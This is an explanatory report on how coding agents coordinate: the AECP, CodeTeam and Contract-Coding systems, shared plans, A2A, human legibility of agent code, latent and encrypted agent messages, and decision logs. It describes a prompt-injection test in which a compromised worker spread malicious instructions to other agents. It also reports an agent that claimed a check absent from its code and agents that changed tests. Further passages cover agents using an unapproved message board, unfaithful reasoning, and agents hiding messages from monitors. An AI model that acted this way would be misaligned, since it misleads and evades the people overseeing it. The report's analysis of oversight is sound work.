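In the Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol (AECP; Xue, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), agents can't send each other messages. They share information only through two kinds of structured record, called artifacts, which the harness acts on. The researchers designed the protocol in response to failures like those in CooperBench, where agents heard about a partner's plan and then ignored it. *AECP* also analyzes a team that used ordinary messages on 104 tasks. Its agents used 26.8% of their tokens finding out things another agent already knew, and 22.2% redoing work because of incompatible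 decisions. These percentages are based on a language model's labels. The researchers confirmed all 50 of the flagged cases they checked, but this doesn't show how many cases the model missed.

A lead agent divides the program into modules and gives each one an owner. The workers then write their modules in parallel in a shared folder.

Knowledge artifacts hold findings about the code:

1. A worker records a finding and the file, function or directory it applies to. For example, it might note that `getUserProfile` returns `None` if the user doesn't exist.
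2. The worker can attach a short test. The harness runs it and rejects the finding if the test disproves it. Findings without a test are still allowed, but carry the label "unchecked".
3. When another worker opens the relevant code, the harness adds the finding to the text that the worker receives. It adds at most five findings at a time and cuts each to 280 characters. It also forwards new findings to the owners of related modules.
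4. A worker that doubts a finding can flag it. The harness then reruns the test and withdraws the finding if it fails.

Contract artifacts hold interface agreements:

1. The owner of a module declares its functions and classes, how to use them and what they return. The harness creates stubs, so that other workers can refer to them immediately.
2. Workers register which of these functions and classes their own code uses.
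3. When the owner submits the finished module, the harness compares it with the latest contract without running the code. If there is a definite mismatch, it rejects the module, and the owner has to correct the code or revise the contract. If the harness can't tell, it lets the module through.
4. If the owner revises the contract, the harness notifies the registered workers affected. They can't finish their tasks until they have read the new version and registered again.

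In the address book, changing the result of `find` from a list to a dictionary would block the agent responsible for `emails_of` until it had read the change. The harness doesn't check whether the agent then corrects the loop in `emails_of`. It also can't notify an agent that never registered, and it wouldn't detect that `find` had begun to include archived contacts.

### Results with AECP

Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on three benchmarks, in which agents build a whole Python project from a written description. They compared it with three alternatives:

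- a single agent;
- a team that had the same lead, plan and shared folder, but used free-form messages;
- a team modeled on Geng and Neubig's CAID, with separate worktrees and a manager.

Each team had three workers. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, AECP passed 52.1% of the tests and the single agent passed 47.1%. The reported relative gains imply that the team with a manager passed about 48% and the messaging team about 41%. AECP took 16.5% less time than the messaging team and 24.9% less than the team with a manager, but used 46% more tokens than the single agent.

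The results for Claude Opus 4.8 on NL2Repo, the largest of the benchmarks with 104 tasks, were as follows:

| Set-up | Tests passed | Average time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 65% | 868 seconds | 7.5 million |
| Team with free messages | 51% | 1,194 seconds | 6.9 million |
| Isolated workers and a manager | 66% | 1,753 seconds | 10.5 million |
| AECP | 68% | 775 seconds | 10.1 million |

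AECP clearly outperformed the messaging team, but its lead over the single agent was about the size of the usual variation between runs. On another benchmark, Doc2Repo, the single agent scored 71% with this model and AECP scored 70%.

The benefit also depends on how hard the task is. In a run with Claude Opus 4.6, the single agent did best on easy tasks and was slightly ahead on medium ones, while AECP did best on hard ones. When the lead agent could choose the number of workers, it used only one worker for 39 of the 104 tasks. This cut the average time by 18.6% without lowering the average score.

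Knowledge artifacts and contracts both seem to save work. Adding a shared folder with knowledge artifacts to the managed team reduced token use from 12.3 million to 9.2 million, though some of this reduction may be due to the folder itself. Adding contracts reduced it further, to 8.0 million. The harness rejected 16% of submitted modules and had to notify workers of a revised contract in 62% of tasks. A language model judged that agents used only 36% of the findings the harness delivered. Findings that had passed a test made up 71% of those delivered but 88% of those used, so attaching a test seems worthwhile.

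### When CodeTeam and Contract-Coding detect a departure

Two other systems from 2026 also give agents a contract but check it differently.

*CodeTeam* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) has four agents propose competing designs and a fifth choose one. The chosen design lists every file, its owner, its public functions and the files it depends on. Agents see summaries of the interfaces they need but not the full code behind them. When an agent finishes a file, it lists the changed functions and affected files in its commit message, and the system updates the summaries. After each small batch of files, or each layer of files that depend on earlier ones, a testing agent writes temporary tests and sends any failures to the owners.

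*Contract-Coding* (Lin, Zhao and Shi, 2026) uses one shared document as the contract. When an agent marks a task as done, a critic agent compares the code with the document, and an automatic audit looks for missing parts and changed signatures. In one run, agents were building an airplane game. The collision code used the player's width and height, but the agent that wrote the player code had followed the contract, which mentioned neither. A reviewing agent saw that the contract was at fault, added the two measurements and sent the task back.

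| System | When it checks the code | What does the checking | When other agents learn of a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECP | When the owner submits a module | Software that compares the code's form with the contract | Immediately, and they must read it before finishing |
| CodeTeam | After a batch or layer of files | Tests that run the code | After the owner commits the file |
| Contract-Coding | After an agent marks a task as done | A critic agent and an automatic audit | After all agents in the current round have finished |

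Xue and colleagues criticize CodeTeam for missing any departure that its tests don't exercise, and Contract-Coding because an agent may complete a whole module before it learns that the contract has changed. Both points are fair, but AECP and Contract-Coding both check a module only once it is finished, so they differ mainly in how revisions spread. Unlike AECP's comparison, CodeTeam's tests can catch wrong behavior behind a correct signature, as with the archived contacts. A project could easily use both the tests and the comparison.

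Nobody has compared the three systems directly, but Wang and colleagues switched off parts of CodeTeam one at a time. Without updates to the interface summaries, CodeTeam's projects resembled the reference projects less closely, and their test pass rate fell by 3.4 percentage points, although that drop could be due to chance. Without the testing agent and the repairs it prompted, the pass rate fell by 7.2 points, a much clearer effect. Giving agents the full code instead of summaries made almost no difference to the projects' structure.

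The overall gains from contracts are modest. CodeTeam passed 48.3% of the tests on NL2Repo, compared with 45.8% for a single agent with the same amount of computing. None of CodeTeam's 520 attempts passed every test. Lin and colleagues report a larger effect on the airplane game, where removing the contract lowered the success rate from 100% to 65%. On their hardest game, working in parallel took less than half as long as working in sequence, and both had a success rate of 47%. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and ran each game only ten times.

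### The Thoughtworks exercise

The agents in these systems coordinated as their designers intended, but at Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, agents began to use a shared board that nobody had planned. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes a four-day exercise in Barcelona in which ten engineers used coding agents to build a system that helps staff in airline control centers decide which flights to cancel and which planes to swap when something goes wrong. The airline was simulated and there was no client.

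All the agents worked in one repository from a specification with numbered sections. They wrote a plan for each piece of work, stored it in the repository and updated it as they went. With so many agents at work, builds began to have problems, so the engineers told the agents to continually commit, fetch the latest changes and push. The engineers wanted to catch errors early, but the frequent syncing also meant that every agent regularly received all the others' plans.

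One agent was writing a search for possible recovery plans, and another was writing the evaluator that checks whether a recovery plan is valid. The search needed the evaluator, and both agents' work plans recorded where the two would connect, which served as a rough interface contract. An agent claimed a line of work by marking it as in progress, and the other agent then left it alone. The work plans also served as a schedule, because each agent could see when the other had finished a line and it was free to continue. It could also read notes on how the finished work had been done.

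The engineers noticed this and began to use it. For example, they told one agent to watch the repository for a cost model that a colleague's agent was building and to integrate it when it arrived, and the agent did.

The constant pushes overloaded the automated tests, so the engineers went back to pushing only larger, finished changes, and the agents stopped getting steady updates. Edwards-Alexander therefore recommends keeping the board separate from version control, and doubts that the same prompts would reliably produce this behavior again. The exercise shows that agents working for ten different people can coordinate through ordinary text files without a central planner, but it had no comparison group to measure how much time the board saved.

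### What A2A leaves to the project

Agents from different developers also need a common format for exchanging requests. Google introduced an open standard for this, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and has since become part of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. More than 150 organizations back it, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

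Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the standard defines four things. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task has an identifier and a state, such as "working", "completed" or "input required". Messages carry text, files or data, and artifacts are the results of a task. The address book's agent could use A2A to send labels to a printing company's agent, follow the task's progress and answer a question about paper size.

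Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, neither agent sees the other's tools, memory or plans. This makes sense between companies, but A2A doesn't cover what agents in a shared repository most need to agree on, such as who may edit `contacts.py`, what `find` returns and who merges the result. A project has to add its own rules for these.

### Which channels a person can use

Plans in a repository are probably the easiest channel for a person to use, because anyone on the project can see what an agent is working on and change the next step in a text editor. But many agents' plans never leave one developer's computer. According to a summary by the conference organizer AI Engineer, the designer Maggie Appleton warned in a talk that an agent can write a plan that no teammate sees and its own user barely reads. Colleagues then first see the agent's decisions in a pull request, after the code is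 written. In *One Developer, Two Dozen Agents, Zero Alignment*, Appleton presents a prototype called Ace, in which colleagues and agents share one workspace. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* recommends making new communication channels public within the company by default and always recording decisions where people and agents can find them.

Direct messages are harder to follow. *How Claude Code Agent Teams Actually Works*, an unofficial analysis by snowan, reports that Claude Code keeps each agent's inbox as a file on the user's computer, so a determined user could read it. Understanding one decision, though, might require piecing together several inboxes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving each task an identifier that stays with it whenever one agent delegates to another, because tracing the cause of a failure is otherwise practically impossible.

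Contracts are fairly easy to read because they are short and have a fixed form. Lin and colleagues argue that a readable contract lets people check a system before it runs. AECP makes it harder for a person to change an agreement, because its rules respond only to actions by the workers. A person would need a separate tool or have to ask an agent to make the change.

AECP improved on the messaging team's results, but this doesn't show that banning messages between agents helps. AECP removed messages and also added artifacts, stubs and checks. No team had both messages and artifacts, so the improvement may come entirely from the additions.

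The same problem affects the security test. Xue and colleagues gave one worker malicious instructions, disguised as a compatibility requirement, and told it to pass them on. When workers could send messages, the instructions reached another worker in 19 of 20 cases, and a worker followed them in eight. With AECP, the instructions never reached another worker, because the compromised worker tried to send messages and AECP has none. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test instructions hidden in artifacts or code. Knowledge artifacts could be a serious weakness, since they contain free text that the harness automatically shows to other agents.

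A ban on messages between agents gives the person in charge fewer places to look, but it also removes information. An AECP contract records that `find` now returns a dictionary, but has no field for why the agent changed it or whether another agent objected. If two agents disagree because their principals want different things, their messages may be the only sign that a person needs to decide.

A ban may also fail to stop agents from talking to each other. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) studied teams of five coding agents. Some of its experiments replaced the message board with a shared folder. No instruction mentioned the folder, and it contained only a note asking agents to share what they had found. AECP's workers also share a folder, so they could leave each other notes there even without a message tool. A person who relied on the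 artifacts would miss those notes.

It therefore seems better to let agents talk but treat an agreement as binding only once it is in a contract or plan that people can see and edit. A person could then follow the decisions without reading every message, and look up the conversation when the reasons matter. The harness can enforce part of this rule by rejecting code that doesn't match the contract, but if two agents agree to drop a feature without recording it, there is no code to check.

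## Whether people can follow agent-written code and messages

Making agreements and agent-written code visible to people helps only if people can understand them. How well people can follow the code depends partly on whether agents write it for people or for other agents.

### Legibility, transparency and interpretability

Legibility is how easily a given reader can understand code, messages or records, so it makes little sense to call a codebase legible without saying who the reader is. The line `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)` is legible to a Python programmer, but not to someone who has never programmed. A test log of 5,000 lines may be legible to an agent and practically useless to both people.

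Transparency only means that the reader has access to the material. A public repository with a million lines of code is transparent even if nobody understands it. Messages can also be easy to understand without being transparent, as when two agents write to each other in plain English but the harness hides the exchange from the user.

Interpretability concerns whether researchers can explain how the numbers inside a model lead to a particular output. A person can check a sorting function without that explanation, just as they can check a colleague's code without knowing how the colleague's brain produced it. Interpretability becomes relevant when someone asks why an agent did something, or when agents exchange their internal numbers directly.

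A system can also be harder to understand than any of its parts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a reviewer may be unable to piece together what a group of agents did, even with a readable log of every action. Someone could understand any one of the 1,000 commits Cursor's agents made in an hour and still not know how the browser as a whole was changing.

### OpenAI's codebase without hand-written code

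In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI started a new repository, having decided that people would write none of its code. Lopopolo reported in February 2026 that after five months the repository held about a million lines, including tests, internal tools and documentation. Codex had written all of it, even the first version of AGENTS.md, the file of instructions for agents working in the repository. Three engineers, later seven, had directed Codex through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. Hundreds of people within OpenAI have used the product.

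Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and a clear structure to work in. AGENTS.md is now a short guide to a folder of documents on design, architecture, security and other topics. Automated checks test whether these documents are current and link to each other. An agent also regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

Small changes get a temporary plan. For complex work, agents keep a plan in the repository with a log of their progress and decisions. Finished plans stay there under version control, so an agent that starts months later can find out what earlier agents intended.

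Each area of the product's code, such as settings, has the same six layers, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Shared services such as login must come through a single interface. Linters, programs that inspect code without running it, reject code that breaks these rules. Codex wrote the linters too, and their error messages include repair instructions that go straight into the agent's context window. Other linters enforce naming rules and limit file size.

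The code still got worse over time, because agents copy whatever patterns they find, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up after the agents, and couldn't keep up. They wrote down a set of "golden principles", such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Agents now scan the code regularly for violations and propose small repairs. Most repairs take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically.

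Lopopolo describes the codebase as "optimized first for Codex's legibility". An agent can't use a decision that exists only in a chat thread or in somebody's memory, so the team moved as much knowledge as possible into the repository. It preferred established, "boring" technologies, which tend to be well represented in models' training data. It sometimes had Codex rewrite part of a public library so that the agent could inspect and change all the code it relied on. The agents can also start their own copy of the product, operate it in a browser and search its logs. Given one prompt, Codex can now reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it, record a second video and merge the change.

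Böckeler, an engineer at Thoughtworks, notes in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (2026) that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. Böckeler also finds that the measures all serve the internal quality of the code, and that Lopopolo does not explain how the team verifies that the product does what it should. This second criticism is slightly unfair, given the browser tests and videos, but Lopopolo gives no figures for bugs or for how well the engineers know their own product. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such a codebase stays coherent over several years.

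### Whether code that suits agents also suits people

If code that is easy for agents to read is also easy for people, optimizing for agents costs nothing in human oversight. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. Neither an agent nor a person can take in a large project all at once.
2. The same things therefore help both of them, such as clear names, small files, a predictable structure and accurate documentation.
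3. A team that relies on agents has to maintain these things, because its agents work badly without them.
4. An agent-first codebase should therefore be at least as legible to people as one that people write by hand.

The first premise is true, and Lopopolo uses it when comparing organizing code for Codex to helping new engineers find their way around. For the second, Böckeler reports repeatedly seeing that "what's good for humans is good for AI". But the argument depends on the reverse, that what is good for AI is good for humans, which doesn't follow. The third premise is the most convincing. According to Lopopolo, companies usually put off such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but this team needed it almost from the start.

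Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the volume of code in agent-first development also makes it harder for people to read. OpenAI's million lines in five months come to about 2,200 lines per day for each of three engineers, weekends included. Someone who reads 500 lines an hour would need more than four hours every day, and would still miss all the code that agents wrote and later replaced. OpenAI's team isn't unusual in this. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000.

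Like people, agents can consider only so much at once, because their context window is limited. But they read very fast, and a team can start more of them, so they don't share people's limit on how much they can get through in a day. A clear structure helps a person find the right file when something breaks, but it doesn't give them time to read everything else.

Lopopolo concedes that the agent-written code doesn't always match human stylistic preferences, but accepts this as long as the code is correct, maintainable and legible to future agents. Much of this mismatch is probably harmless, since programmers disagree about style anyway. Rewriting library functions creates a clearer conflict between human and agent readers. The agent benefits from having the code in the repository, but every newcomer has to learn the team's own version, whereas many engineers already know popular libraries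 from earlier jobs.

Code can also confuse people when it follows rules that only agents still read, even if the rules file is open to everyone. Suppose the address book's AGENTS.md tells agents never to delete a contact, only to archive it. An agent then writes a `find` function that includes archived contacts, so that nothing seems to be lost. A programmer who reads only the code may find this strange and "correct" it, not knowing that it follows from a rule.

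Enforced rules can also reduce how much people have to read. An engineer can stop checking the order of the layers in every pull request, but only if they know the rule and have good reason to trust the linter that enforces it. In the project that Ferris and Bonilla studied, agents could propose lessons to keep for later sessions, but the person in charge had to approve each one, which gave her a chance to learn about new rules before they affected any code.

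### How well people understand code they didn't write

Ferris and Bonilla also cite *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that measured what people understand of code an agent wrote for them. In it, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

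The students had 50 minutes and didn't know a test would follow. They then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, apart from short excerpts in some questions. For example, they had to pick out functions their code contained or explain what an excerpt was for. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their own game, with only the chatbot to help.

Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but their average score on the questions was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. When extending their games, students who had used the agent did only slightly better than the others, despite starting from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

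Some of these results matter more for oversight than others. Remembering which functions exist is of limited use to a reviewer who can look them up. Reviewers do need to predict how a code change would affect a program's behavior, and the agent group did not do clearly worse on questions of this kind about the game. The extension task is better evidence that the lack of understanding had practical consequences.

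How students used the agent also seems to matter. The seven who accepted its changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. This is weak evidence because the groups were small and the file-by-file group had better prior knowledge. That group still scored below the average for students who had used the chatbot. Students also understood their code better when the agent had written fewer lines and fewer comments. This is only a correlation among 27 people, but it suggests that limiting file size may help people as well as agents, while extra comments may not.

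*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared three kinds of code more directly. Its 35 participants included students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone, produced another with a language model, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three methods, such as a plus in place of a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

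| Code | Errors found | Average time spent | Wrong markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with a language model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

The unseen method had five errors and the others had four, which explains only a little of the extra time. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in code they had written with the model.

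On tasks this small, using the model still saved time overall. It cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to about 14 and a half, while finding the errors later took only half a minute longer. Three participants who saw little or no difference in their understanding expected the difference to grow with the size of the task, but the experiment didn't test this. People didn't use the time they saved to check more carefully. Ten admitted that they had only glanced at the generated code, which one called "a problem for my future self", and participants ran the program and its tests about as often with the model as without it.

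The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to agent-first development. An engineer who directs several agents hasn't worked through each change with a model, and a colleague who reviews the pull request has seen even less of the work. The participants in that row missed a third of the errors in a single method, even though they had a description of what it should do and knew that it contained errors. Reviewers of real pull requests usually don't know whether there are any errors, or how many.

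Participants' explanations for their difficulties weren't always reliable. One participant found the unseen code easier than the code from their own session with the model and thought this was because a person had written the unseen code, but a model had generated both.

Other experiments had mixed results. Oertel and colleagues summarize one in which 52 developers learned a new programming library, and those who used AI help did worse on a later quiz. Another, with 21 participants, found no major difference in comprehension. In a third, with 15, GitHub Copilot improved people's work on an existing codebase but not their understanding of it, although those who checked its output often understood more. With so few participants, the studies that found no difference could easily have missed one. All three experiments tested people working with a single assistant, mostly on small tasks, so they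 don't directly measure how well people understand a large program that many agents wrote.

### Relying on checks instead of reading

One response is that people may not need to read the code. Ferris and Bonilla compare agent-written code to the machine code produced by the compiler for FORTRAN, a programming language from 1957. Programmers had previously written machine code by hand. As inspecting every instruction became impractical, people came to rely on other methods, such as standard test suites and mathematical proofs that a compiler was correct. Few programmers today read the machine code behind their programs, and hardly anyone sees this as a loss of control.

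The comparison has limits, as Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge. A compiler translates a precise program, whereas an agent has to guess what a vague request means and may change the tests that are supposed to check its work. FORTRAN programmers could also read their own programs. If nobody reads the agents' code, nobody knows the most precise description of what the software does.

In their case study, a woman with no formal training in software engineering used agents to build and run a system for a healthcare practice, including scheduling and payroll. She couldn't usefully review the code, so she approved plans, tried new features in a private test version and relied on automated checks for the rest. This worked well for anything she could see on the screen but badly for things like backups, because several monitors showed only that some step in the backup process had happened, not that a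 usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without warning. Another report calculated its success rate only from checks that had returned a result, so checks that never ran were left out.

All these reports were easy to read, and they misled her because they looked complete. She started having agents recreate known faults to see whether the tests would catch them, explaining, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." This is sensible and requires no knowledge of the code, although somebody first has to think of the fault. The study covers only one person and one system, so it can't show whether her approach led to fewer errors than ordinary code review would have.

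### How agents can exchange internal states

So far, agents have had to put their messages into words. But language models work with long lists of numbers, which one agent can pass to another without turning them into text.

When a model reads text, it turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings pass through many layers, and each layer's output is called a hidden state. Each layer also stores a "key" and a "value" for every token, so the model can refer back to earlier text without processing it again. This store is called the KV cache. To write, the model uses its last hidden state to choose one token from its vocabulary, adds that token to the text, and starts on the next.

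An agent that sends a written message must turn numbers into words, and the receiving agent must turn the words back into numbers. Latent communication skips both steps. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 works on latent communication, and in most of them agents pass on embeddings, hidden states or KV caches. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits of information, whereas a hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 32 bits each takes up 131,072 bits. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a message usually has many tokens and the receiver may have no use for most of the bits in the hidden state.

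Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a method called LatentMAS that needs no additional training:

1. The first agent reads the question and its instructions. Instead of choosing a token, it feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, after a conversion that makes it resemble an embedding. It does this up to 80 times without writing anything.
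2. The system copies the agent's KV cache, which now covers both what the agent read and what it worked out.
3. The system puts this cache in front of the next agent's own cache. The next agent continues as if it had already processed everything in it.
4. Only the last agent writes its answer as text.

### What latent communication saves

Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS improved accuracy by up to 14.6% across nine benchmarks. It also produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens than teams that exchanged text and was 4 to 4.3 times as fast. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two of the benchmarks involve programming, but their tasks are to write short, separate functions rather than to change a shared repository.

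Much of LatentMAS's token saving depends on comparing it with a text-based team. On a set of easy science questions, a text-based team using the smallest Qwen model produced 2,420 tokens, a single agent 724 and LatentMAS 581. LatentMAS thus used 76% fewer tokens than the other team, but only 20% fewer than the single agent. It was also the most accurate, at 98.6%, compared with 96.4% for the text-based team and 95.4% for the single agent.

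It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from what one agent tells another. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced the latent message with one that the sender had produced for a different problem. If only the message's content helps, this should remove the whole benefit. On difficult math problems, the correct message raised a small model's score by 15 points and a message about the wrong problem raised it by 8.33, so less than half of the gain, 6.67 points, came from content about the problem at hand. On easier problems, the wrong message lowered the small model's score by 6.17 points and the right content added 5.17, for a net loss of one point. With a larger model, both effects were reversed. The samples were small, but the experiment shows that a higher score doesn't prove that the agents communicated anything useful.

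Speed depends on the hardware as well. Liu gives a simple condition for when it pays to send internal states:

time saved > setup time + *S*/*B* + conversion time + insertion time

Here *S* is the size of the data and *B* is the speed of the connection. A KV cache grows with the length of the text and the number of layers, so sending it between two machines can take longer than writing and reading a message. Newer methods are designed to send less data. For example, *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache of a single layer. In *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), sending only part of the cache largely preserved performance on tests that included writing code.

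Combining caches in this way usually requires all agents to run the same model, and *Agent Primitives* (2026) restricts its experiments for that reason. The method would suit a company's team of identical agents much better than a project where people bring agents from different developers.

### What a human reader loses

A person can read a text message immediately, search for it later and quote it when something goes wrong. If agents exchange KV caches instead, the system could save every number, but a person couldn't understand them without special tools. *LatentLens* (2026), which aims to improve this kind of communication, warns that errors may spread from agent to agent without leaving any trace in text.

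In the address book, one agent may wrongly assume that no two contacts share a name. If it writes to its partner that "names are unique, so a dictionary will do", a person who reads the message can object. If the agent passes on its internal state instead, people may not notice the assumption until one of two contacts named Adam disappears. They could still find the error in the code, tests and commits, which would remain text, but they would lose the plans and reasons that might have revealed it sooner.

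For settings where people need to audit the agents, Liu suggests sending a short readable statement along with the internal state. This helps somewhat, but the receiving agent acts on both, and the two may not agree. Liu cites evidence that checks on the text alone can miss tampering with the cache, so a person who reads only the statement could miss it too.

### Codex's encrypted messages

No widely used coding system is publicly known to exchange internal states in this way. Outside developers couldn't add it to most commercial models, because it requires access to the model's internals. The companies that run those models could do it on their own servers, where others would have trouble noticing.

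OpenAI's agents write to each other in text, according to OpenAI's published instructions for its multi-agent service. But developers often can't read these messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that in early June 2026, Codex began encrypting the tasks that a main agent gives to its subagents. The session history now shows an unreadable string instead of the task description. After complaints, OpenAI apparently made GPT-5.5's messages readable again, but encryption remained compulsory for two of the three GPT-5.6 models.

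The documentation for the multi-agent service, which now also covers GPT-6.2, still describes messages between agents as encrypted. Developers can see which agent wrote to which and every call an agent makes to the developer's own tools, but not what the agents wrote to each other. The service also doesn't provide summaries of the models' reasoning in this mode. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page from before the change, a person using Codex itself could at least switch between the subagents' threads, watch them work, and have Codex redirect or stop them.

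OpenAI had not explained the encryption when The Decoder reported on it. Some developers suspect that it is meant to stop competitors from training models on the messages, but it may simply protect users' data. Unlike a KV cache, the messages would be readable if they were not encrypted. One developer has asked for a readable copy on the user's own computer. This would let that user read the messages, but it would also give competitors the material that OpenAI may be trying to protect.

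People can also miss messages because they don't know where to look. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that agents in an evaluation had used a message board that nobody had approved.

### Whether the text gives the real reasons

Even a message that a person can find and understand may not give the agent's actual reasons. Many models write out a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before they answer or act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes it as well established that this text can differ from the strategy a model actually follows. The paper still calls the chain of thought one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions, because the model uses it to work through the problem. For some tasks, a model can't reach the solution without writing down certain steps.

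Messages to other agents and to people are probably weaker evidence than that. An agent typically writes a commit message or a handoff after the work is done, and the work doesn't depend on the explanation being right. In CooperBench, an agent wrote a clear message reporting a check that was not in the merged code.

It helps to separate an agent's claims about what it did from its claims about why. Suppose an agent writes that it changed `find` to return a dictionary because this makes searches faster. A person can confirm the change by reading the code and can check the speed by timing a search before and after, but they can't confirm that speed was the reason. The agent may have made the change to get a failing test to pass, and then described the most obvious benefit.

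An agent's reasons don't matter much for many decisions about code, since a change that loses a contact is bad whatever the reason. They matter more when a person has to predict what the agent will do next or decide whether to give it more freedom. The agents' messages can also become less informative over time if people read them and block or penalize agents for what they write, because the agents may learn to hide it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that they could even start communicating in secret codes. A team that wants honest messages should be careful about using them to score or train its agents, and should judge the work mainly by the code and by tests that the agents can't change.

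## Shared records of decisions and changes

Code and tests are the best evidence of what agents have built, but they don't show the decisions and changes that led to it. Suppose one person asks for the address book to list names from A to Z by default, another asks for Z to A, and the finished program lists them from A to Z. Someone who opens the repository a month later can't tell whether a person chose this order, one agent overwrote another's work, or an agent dropped the second request without telling anyone.

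A pull request adds a description and sometimes a discussion, but only if the work reaches that stage. Sarkar (2026) points out in *Before the Pull Request* that an agent that abandons a duplicate fix never opens a pull request, so when two agents work on the same task, only the first to finish leaves a record.

Rejected designs disappear too. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical platform whose assistants must repeatedly check whether a slow tool has finished. Someone later asks agents to "restore callbacks", so that tools notify the assistants when they finish. The right response depends on whether the team rejected callbacks or never built them, but the current specification doesn't show which.

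### Events, reasons and commitments

A person who arrives later may have quite different questions, which call for different records:

| Record | Question it answers | Address book example | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of events | What happened, in what order, and who did it? | Agent 2 claimed `contacts.py` at 9:10 and merged its change at 9:55 | Add entries and never change old ones |
| Record of reasons | Why this option and not another? | The team chose a dictionary for speed and rejected an index | Keep old entries, but mark those that a later decision replaced |
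| Statement of commitments | What must stay true now, and who can change it? | `find` returns every matching contact | Remove whatever no longer holds |

A log and a list of commitments are hard to keep in one file because they need different upkeep. Old log entries have to be left alone to remain reliable evidence, but the list needs regular editing to remove rules that no longer apply.

In 2011, Michael Nygard introduced the architecture decision record, a short document that typically covers the situation, the decision and its consequences. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that these records are especially valuable for work with agents because code and tests don't preserve the reasoning behind a choice. *Lore* (2026) argues that they cover large choices, such as which database to use, but miss the far more common small ones, such as how one function handles errors.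 They also go stale because they are separate files. *Lore* proposes putting reasons in commit messages, which Git ties permanently to the change they explain. This makes it easy to find the reason for a line of code, but it doesn't provide a list of the decisions still in force.

### How grite records events

Sarkar built grite, an open-source task tracker for agents that share a repository without a central server. It stores its log in the repository under a separate Git reference, `refs/grite/wal`, so agents can exchange the log through ordinary fetches and pushes without cluttering the project's files.

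When an agent creates, comments on or closes a task, or does something similar, grite records an event with the type of action, the agent's identifier and the time in milliseconds. Each event is identified by a hash, a number that grite calculates from the event's contents, so if somebody alters the contents, they no longer match the hash. A forger could calculate a new hash, so proving who wrote an event also takes a digital signature, which grite supports but doesn't require.

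Agents claim tasks with leases, and grite logs each time an agent obtains, renews, releases or fails to get one. The leases are advisory, so an agent can ignore them.

Each agent has its own copy of the log. To reconcile copies, grite pools their events, sorts them by time, then by agent, then by event identifier, and rebuilds every task using fixed rules:

- **Title, description and state:** the last write wins.
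- **Labels, assignees and dependencies:** grite combines the changes as a set, so two agents can add different labels without losing either.
- **Comments:** grite keeps them all.

If two agents rename a task at nearly the same time, every copy ends up with the later title. The log keeps the earlier one, and grite marks the overwrite as a conflict, so a person can find out whose version prevailed. But the outcome depends only on the times, not on whose principal had the authority to decide. Without a central server, an agent may even win because its computer's clock runs fast.

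### How grite differs from Beads

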